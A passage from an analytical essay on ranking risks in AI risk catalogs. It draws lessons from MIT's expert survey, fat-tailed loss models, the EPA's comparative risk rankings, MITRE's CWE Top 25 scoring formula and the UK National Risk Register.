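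MIT's *Severity Rankings* page lets users pick among several of these options, but not enter their own weights. By default, it sorts the risks by their ratings for catastrophic harm, and users can switch to another level, the mean severity or the full distribution. The page wrongly describes the default figure as the percentage of experts who "chose Catastrophic". Each expert divided 100 points among the levels, so a figure of 21.5 percent doesn't mean that about a fifth of them predicted a catastrophe.

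Wall gives the best argument for leaving the weights to users. He adds a fourth question to Kaplan and Garrick's three about a risk, which is how the decision-maker feels about the consequences. He illustrates it with a simulation of what earthquakes would cost over 20 years if a manager did nothing to prepare. A manager who regards any cost above 20 units as a loss should conclude that the risk is significant, while one who sets that threshold above about 28 units should conclude that it isn't, even though both accept the same forecast.

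Wall says that Kaplan and Garrick left out preferences because they wanted to inform the public and let the democratic process decide how much each outcome matters. A catalog's curators could do the same by publishing probabilities without weights. A company could then try several sets of weights and publish the one that makes its own products look safest. Regulators could prevent this by requiring companies to choose their weights before they see the results, or to report the ranking under several standard sets of weights.

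### Ranges instead of ranks

A numbered list also makes small differences look important. If dangerous capabilities are listed first and power centralization fourth, the gap between them looks clear, even though the intervals for their chances of causing catastrophe overlap widely.

The MIT team could fix this with bootstrapping, the method behind its intervals. It could rank the risks again for each redrawn panel and report that a risk usually comes between, say, second and seventh. Risks with similar ranges could share a tier. Tiers would partly recreate the matrix's problem of grouping very different risks together, so each risk's range should appear next to its tier. Like the intervals, these ranges would reflect only chance differences in who was on the panel.

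### When the largest losses are uncertain

Ranking by expected harm avoids the errors of matrices and averaged levels, and it works well for frequent losses of moderate size. An insurer with a million small policies can set prices by expected loss because good and bad luck mostly cancel out. Ranking this way is much less reliable when most of the expected harm comes from outcomes nobody has seen. Cyberattacks may be an example. The SaferAI team thinks the damage per attack probably has a fat tail, meaning extreme losses are rare but still add substantially to the expected harm.

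*Dark Speculation* (2025) separates the frequency of AI catastrophes from the size of the loss in each one. Its simplest model uses an exponential distribution for the losses, in which the chance of a larger loss falls very quickly. A common alternative is a power law, in which the chance of exceeding $x$ is

$$P(L > x) = \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $x_0$ is the smallest possible loss and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the chance falls. This table compares three possible models of the same attack, with $x_0$ at \$1 billion for the two power laws:

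| Model of losses | Average loss | Chance of more than \$10 billion | Chance of more than \$100 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | \$3 billion | 3.6% | About 3 in a quadrillion |
| Power law, $\alpha = 1.5$ | \$3 billion | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Power law, $\alpha = 1.1$ | \$11 billion | 7.9% | 0.6% |

The exponential model and the power law with an $\alpha$ of 1.5 have the same average loss, so they would tie in a ranking by expected harm. Yet a loss of more than \$100 billion is practically impossible under the exponential model and has a one-in-a-thousand chance under the power law. A government deciding whether to prepare for a national emergency needs to know which model is right.

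The two power laws show that expected harm can also be unstable. Lowering $\alpha$ from 1.5 to 1.1 nearly quadruples the average loss, and at 1.0 the formula gives an infinite average. Real losses can't exceed everything people own, so the true average is finite, but it still depends heavily on losses far larger than any on record. Two or three past events are too few to tell these values of $\alpha$ apart. The chance of losing more than \$10 billion changes less, rising from 3.2 percent at 1.5 to 7.9 percent at 1.1 and 10 percent at 1.0.

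For rare and extreme risks, it is therefore better to report the expected harm alongside the chance that the harm will exceed a few stated amounts, with a range for each. These figures still involve guesswork. The 0.1 percent chance of a \$100 billion loss depends on the choice of model just as the average does, and *Dark Speculation* notes that even the simplest calculation requires analysts to specify how large the losses could be. But readers can see which figures depend on that choice, which they couldn't do with only a single expected value.

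### From the largest risk to the best action

An organization can't decide what to do first from a ranking of risks alone, even a perfect one. As Wall explains, a manager also needs to know how much each available measure would reduce the risk and how much it would cost. MIT FutureTech describes risks in the upper right of the scatterplot as concerns "requiring immediate attention", but whether a risk deserves money now depends on what the money would achieve.

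Suppose a city has \$10 million to spend. An attack on its power grid has an expected loss of \$1 billion a year, and invoice fraud has an expected loss of \$100 million.

| | Attack on the grid | Invoice fraud |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss per year | \$1 billion | \$100 million |
| Cost of the best available measure | \$10 million | \$10 million |
| Reduction in risk | 1% | 50% |
| Expected loss prevented per year | \$10 million | \$50 million |

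The attack is ten times as large a risk, but the city prevents five times as much harm by spending the money on fraud. The best use of the next \$10 million could be different, because the city would already have made the cheapest improvements against fraud. The answer could also change if the city cares more about avoiding a disaster than about reducing its average losses.

Cox also argues that the categories in a risk matrix can't support a good allocation of resources. Two risks rated red may need very different amounts of money, and one rated green may have a fix that costs almost nothing.

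The expert survey's ranking reflects only how dangerous the risks seem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that the team didn't ask which measures would work, what they would cost or what side effects they might have. In its scenario with cost-effective measures, some risks fell more than others, which suggests that they may be easier to reduce. But a large drop doesn't show that a risk is cheap to reduce because, as the team points out, risks with higher ratings had more room to fall and work on some of them may already be under way.

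The paper suggests that a catastrophic risk nobody knows how to reduce may call for a different kind of response, such as restricting a system's use, pausing its development or helping society adapt. A moderate risk with an easy fix may deserve attention sooner than its rank implies.

Actions also don't match risks one to one. A developer that protects its model from theft makes cyberattacks, weapons development and disinformation harder for anyone who would have used a stolen copy. Suppose this protection costs \$10 million and prevents \$20 million in expected losses from each of the three risks, or \$60 million in total. That is more than the city would prevent by spending the same amount on fraud. Someone who looks for the best measure against each risk in turn could miss theft protection, because it might not be the best measure against any one of them.

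## What happened when other fields rated their lists

Environmental officials, software security experts and emergency planners also began with long lists of things that could go wrong and later rated them. They had more records of past harm than AI researchers have, but people still disputed the ratings.

### Thirty-one environmental problems

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gets its powers from about a dozen laws, each with its own standards, so it had no common measure for comparing a waste dump with a pesticide. For *Unfinished Business* (1987), EPA staff compared 31 environmental problems. Four work groups each ranked the problems by a different kind of harm: cancer, other illnesses, damage to nature, and "welfare" effects such as damage to crops and buildings. The report didn't merge the four rankings, so nobody had to decide how to weigh cancer cases against damage to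 nature.

GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later summarized the results. The officials considered hazardous waste sites a relatively low risk, yet the sites got a lot of public attention and federal money. Indoor air pollution and pesticides, which the officials thought more dangerous, got far less. Spending matched public opinion better than the officials' rankings. In polls, people were very worried about chemical waste but not about indoor air pollution or global warming.

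The staff ranked the risk that remained under existing controls, so the rankings don't prove that the EPA was wasting its money. Waste sites may have ranked low because the EPA was cleaning them up, in which case cutting the program would raise the risk again. The report acknowledged that the agency's attention may be keeping some problems small.

Readers of the MIT expert survey can make the same mistake, because its ratings already include the effect of existing safeguards. A company that removed its toxic-content filters because toxic content ranked below the top five would be changing the conditions under which the risk was rated.

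The EPA also couldn't freely move money to the items at the top of its list. GAO blamed part of the mismatch on the agency's laws, which gave the EPA little flexibility to set priorities across programs. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*, also cites political and public pressure, bureaucratic habits and poor data.

### The dispute over "worst things first"

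William Reilly, the EPA's administrator, asked the EPA Science Advisory Board to check the 1987 comparison and to compare ways of reducing risks. The board gave the job to a committee of 39 outside experts from universities, state government, industry and public interest groups. Its report, *Reducing Risk* (1990), put the country's spending on environmental protection at about \$100 billion a year, so even a modest shift in priorities could have redirected billions of dollars.

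Arnold & Porter's *Comparative Risk Assessment in New York* (1996) summarizes two arguments for ranking risks. One is that an agency that can't fix every problem should start with the biggest. The other is that numbers make decisions depend more on science and less on politics and public prejudice. New York already ranked risks within some programs, for example by grading inactive hazardous waste sites from one to five. But ranking waste sites against each other is much easier than ranking them against pesticides, because the harms are more alike.

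Critics and supporters of ranking met at a conference in Annapolis, Maryland, in November 1992. *Worst things first?* (Finkel and Golding, 1994) collects the papers, which include three alternatives to the EPA's approach. The first starts with pollution that industry could prevent, whatever its rank. The second starts with the communities that bear the most pollution, because a problem that is small nationally can be severe for the people who live near it. The third focuses on industries where new technology could remove several hazards at once.

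The critics also argued that ranking makes harm to the people affected by low-ranked risks seem acceptable. If a factory can stop poisoning a river cheaply, they saw no reason to make the neighbors wait until the agency had dealt with 20 larger problems. This is a good argument against working through a list strictly from the top. It is much weaker when there isn't enough money for two programs, because the agency has to choose between them even if it refuses to rank them.

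According to the publisher's account of *Worst Things First?*, participants generally agreed that there are several legitimate ways to direct environmental spending but disagreed about whether they could be combined. The book's abstract describes quantitative risk assessment as surprisingly limited for making fine adjustments to policy. Such assessment could still help people notice that a serious problem gets almost no money, as the 1987 comparison had done for indoor air pollution.

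Campaigners also used the comparison to argue for mandatory cost-benefit analysis of all environmental protections, although the EPA staff had compared risks and not the costs and benefits of particular rules. Curators who rate AI risks should expect companies and activists to quote the ratings for purposes the raters never considered.

### Ranking by panels of ordinary people

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tried to fix the way people ranked risks. Florig, Morgan and colleagues found in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (2001) that earlier exercises described risks inconsistently and gave participants materials that made comparison difficult. Nobody had checked whether another group would produce the same ranking.

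The team's method works as follows:

1. Analysts sort the risks into categories and choose a set of attributes, such as expected deaths, illnesses and how uncertain the estimates are.
2. They describe every risk on a summary sheet with the same layout.
3. Each participant ranks the risks as wholes.
4. Each participant also says how much each attribute matters, and the researchers calculate a second ranking from those weights.
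5. Participants compare their two rankings, discuss the risks in a group and revise their answers.

The two rankings act as a check on each other. If a participant says that deaths matter most but ranks a rarely fatal risk first, either the weights or the ranking may need to change. This is more demanding than the MIT survey, which had no question about how its experts weighed deaths against lost money or privacy.

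To test the method, the researchers invented a middle school with 22 health and safety risks. They designed the method mainly for members of the public, but also tried it with 218 risk managers. The managers ranked the risks in two ways, and the two rankings were reasonably consistent. Different groups also produced similar results, even when their members disagreed about which attributes mattered most. This is encouraging for curators of AI risk catalogs who fear that any ranking would divide their readers over values.

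The school was easier to rate than AI, though, because the researchers could fill the summary sheets with estimates of deaths and illnesses. A sheet on AI systems escaping human control would contain mostly disputed guesses, and a panel could agree on a ranking simply because its members had all read the same guesses. The method would work better for AI risks if each sheet showed the range of expert estimates and the reasons for the highest and lowest.

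*Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* describes how the US Department of Homeland Security compared terrorism, smuggling, diseases and invasive species. These threats differ greatly in likelihood and in the kind of harm they cause, which makes them more like the risks in an AI catalog. The department aimed to agree on which threats stood out from the rest, a more realistic goal for 24 AI risks than an exact ranking.

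### A formula for software mistakes

MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a catalog of mistakes that make software and hardware insecure. A weakness is a type of mistake, such as failing to check a password, and a flaw is one instance of it in a particular product. The catalog lists 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), but doesn't rank them. A separate list, the Top 25, contains the most dangerous ones.

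MITRE and its partners built the 2011 list from surveys and interviews with developers, security analysts and vendors. MITRE's *2019 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Errors* (2019) replaced opinion with a formula based on public records of flaws. The current version, in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025), multiplies how common a weakness is by how severe its flaws are on average:

$$\text{Score} = 100 \times \frac{n - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}} \times \frac{c - c_{\min}}{c_{\max} - c_{\min}}$$

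Here $n$ is the number of recorded flaws caused by the weakness, and $c$ is their average severity under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10 by how easily an attacker could use it and how much damage that could do. The minimum and maximum values put both parts on a scale from 0 to 1.

Cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another person's browser, came first in MITRE's *2020 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2020). Out-of-bounds write, in which a program puts data outside the memory set aside for it, came second. MITRE doesn't list the lowest and highest severity it used to calculate the scores, but using 2.1 and 10, with a minimum count of one, reproduces them almost exactly.

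| | Cross-site scripting | Out-of-bounds write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded flaws | 3,788 | 2,225 |
| Average severity | 5.80 | 8.31 |
| Frequency part | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Severity part | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| MITRE's score | 46.82 | 46.17 |

Cross-site scripting ranked first because it was so common, even though its average severity was the lowest of the 25. Hard-coded credentials, such as a password written into a program's code, had an average severity of 8.76 but accounted for only 234 flaws. They scored 5.19 and ranked 20th.

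In *Measurements of the Most Significant* (2021), Galhardo, Bojanova and colleagues showed that this is a general problem. A few weaknesses have thousands of flaws and most have far fewer, so most frequency scores are close to zero. Severity scores are spread more evenly. Frequency therefore decides most of the ranking, although the formula appears to treat the two equally.

Their remedy is to take the logarithm of the number of flaws twice, which brings the counts closer together. Hard-coded credentials have 6 percent as many flaws as cross-site scripting, but taking natural logarithms twice raises that to about 80 percent. Multiplying by the severity parts then gives hard-coded credentials a score of about 0.68 and cross-site scripting 0.47, which reverses their order.

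MITRE's *Supplemental Details* (2022) reports that the Top 25 team tried an experimental version of this remedy. Several weaknesses fell more than ten places, and the team concluded that the criticism seemed to apply to its 2022 list too. The 2025 formula still multiplies the two parts. But because MITRE publishes its formula and data, outsiders could find the problem and propose a solution, which is harder with a ranking based on private judgment.

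The formula also left the ranking dependent on how MITRE grouped weaknesses. In earlier years MITRE had merged many subtypes into broader weaknesses. It stopped in 2025, and improper privilege management dropped off the Top 25, though software hadn't necessarily become safer. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports 219 flaws under that weakness's own name. Including its subtypes would have raised the count to 633 and probably kept it on the list.

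Rating its list gave MITRE a reason to improve the underlying records. For the 2025 edition, MITRE asked 281 organizations that publish flaw records to review 9,468 records, and 170 of the organizations sent corrections or confirmations for 2,459 of those records. A curator who counted AI incidents would also need to ask the people closest to each incident whether its category is right.

### Severity and actual attacks

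CVSS measures how bad a flaw could be, but not how likely attackers are to exploit it. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

Suppose a company can fix only one of two flaws this month. The first has a CVSS severity score of 9.8 and a 0.1 percent chance of being exploited, and the second has a score of 7.5 and a 40 percent chance. A team that used CVSS alone would fix the first, although attackers are 400 times as likely to exploit the second.

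Few recorded flaws are known to have been exploited. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026), CISA's list of known exploited flaws contained 182 from the period covered by the 2025 Top 25, less than half a percent of the 39,080 records the Top 25 used. Even if only a tenth of those records had a critical severity score, and that tenth included every exploited flaw, less than 5 percent of the critical flaws would be known to have been exploited.

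Average severity scores for each type of weakness support the same conclusion. The table combines these averages, from the 2020 edition, with ranks and counts of exploited flaws from MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). Because the data come from different years, the comparison is only a rough test.

| Weakness | Average severity, 2020 edition | Rank, 2025 | Known exploited flaws, 2025 |
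| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-site scripting | 5.80 | 1 | 7 |
| SQL injection | 8.98 | 2 | 4 |
| Cross-site request forgery | 8.08 | 3 | 0 |
| Missing authorization | 6.90 | 4 | 0 |
| OS command injection | 8.52 | 9 | 20 |
| Missing authentication | 8.10 | 21 | 11 |

Cross-site request forgery, which tricks a logged-in user into sending a harmful request, has nearly the same average severity as missing authentication. Yet attackers are known to have exploited 11 missing-authentication flaws and no cross-site request forgery flaws, a difference that severity alone doesn't capture. The Top 25 still ranks cross-site request forgery higher.

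The exploitation list has gaps too. MITRE points out that part of a request forgery attack happens outside the victim's network, where defenders may not see it, so attacks may have occurred even if no cases are known. The numbers are also so small that one additional flaw can change the order after tenth place in MITRE's (2026) ranking of exploited weaknesses.

### How Britain scores national emergencies

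The UK government rates emergencies, many of which have never happened in the form it describes. Its *National Risk Register 2026*, published in July 2026, is the public version of an internal security assessment and covers 95 risks, including pandemics, floods, cyberattacks and power failures.

For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version that is still plausible. They then choose one of five levels for likelihood and one of five for impact, the register's word for severity. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the likelihood levels:

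| Level | Likelihood of the scenario |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Less than 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | More than 25% |

Most likelihood levels span a factor of five, so the scale can separate rare disasters that a matrix with equal steps would group together. Impact covers seven kinds of harm, including harm to human welfare, essential services, the economy and the environment, and the most severe consequences determine the impact level. Experts from industry, universities, charities and local organizations review the assessments. The register rates a future pandemic as catastrophic, with a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent.

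Officials estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years, but that of attacks over two years, because malicious threats change faster. A cyberattack with a 0.8 percent chance over two years is rated level 2. If the danger stayed constant, its chance over five years would be about 2 percent, which is level 3. Someone comparing the cyberattack with a flood on the same grid could therefore underestimate how likely the attack is.

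Officials also revise the ratings when they learn more. In 2026 they raised the impact rating for a water supply failure to catastrophic after further analysis showed much larger effects on essential services. The new edition also draws on the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. The 2023 register rated cyberattacks more crudely. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* reported that it averaged them into one rating, which would hide a rare catastrophic attack among common moderate ones.

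### Why AI has no score of its own

The UK government's risk register does not score AI as a separate risk. The register scores "acute" risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response. The government calls AI a "chronic" risk, a continuous challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. It explained in the 2023 edition that it left chronic risks out to keep the register usable for people who plan for emergencies.

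The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers AI and 25 other long-term problems, such as climate change and antimicrobial resistance. It does not rate their likelihood or impact, because the government considers probability-based methods less effective for systemic, lasting problems. The AI entry describes current evidence, vulnerabilities, possible countermeasures and possible futures. It also links AI to other risks. For example, AI could help someone design a biological weapon or carry out a more sophisticated cyberattack.

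AI can still affect the scores indirectly. Whenever the government updates the register, the officials responsible for each risk must show how chronic risks such as AI could make the emergency worse. If AI makes a biological attack more likely, the increase belongs in the score for biological attacks. This avoids scoring the same disaster under both AI and weapons.

The division works less well for AI systems escaping human control. That could happen suddenly and require an emergency response, which would fit the government's definition of an acute risk. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include such scenarios. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that the science and technology department kept a separate AI risk register that included them. He didn't mention any ratings, so the public still can't compare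 loss of control with a pandemic or a power failure.

### What AI catalogs can borrow

The simplest practice to copy is to score events and link causes to them. Curators could rate a biological attack once and list competition between developers as a factor that makes an attack more likely. They would need another method for power centralization and other gradual changes, which may never produce a single event to score.

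MITRE's formula could work for AI harms that happen often. A curator could count reported incidents of fraud or privacy leaks and combine the counts with severity grades from the MIT incident tracker. Harms that are easy to notice would still get too much weight, as they do in software.

The same formula would be dangerous to use for catastrophes. MITRE deliberately gives rare weaknesses a low score, on the grounds that a mistake developers don't make shouldn't be in the Top 25. But suppose an AI catalog has 1,000 cases of fraud, rated 2 on a five-level severity scale, and no cases of engineered pandemics, which would be rated 5. Fraud would score 25, while engineered pandemics would score zero however severe they were, because the formula multiplies severity by frequency.

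Software experts can also correct their ratings much sooner than AI risk experts can. Within about a year, MITRE could see that its third- and fourth-ranked weaknesses had no known exploited flaws. If one expert gives an AI-assisted pandemic a 1 percent chance each year and another gives it 0.1 percent, ten years without one would do little to show who was right, because the first expert would have put the chance of that result at 90 percent and the second at 99 percent.

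The British register is a better model for these risks than the Top 25, because officials can rate a scenario before it has happened. But its broad levels don't make up for the missing evidence, so the two experts would still choose different levels.

Curators of AI risk catalogs also have less power than a government to act on ratings. Britain uses its risk register to plan for consequences that many emergencies share, and it keeps national stockpiles and expert response teams. Curators of a rated AI catalog would depend on companies, funders and regulators to use it, so they would need to learn which decisions those readers can change before choosing what to rate.
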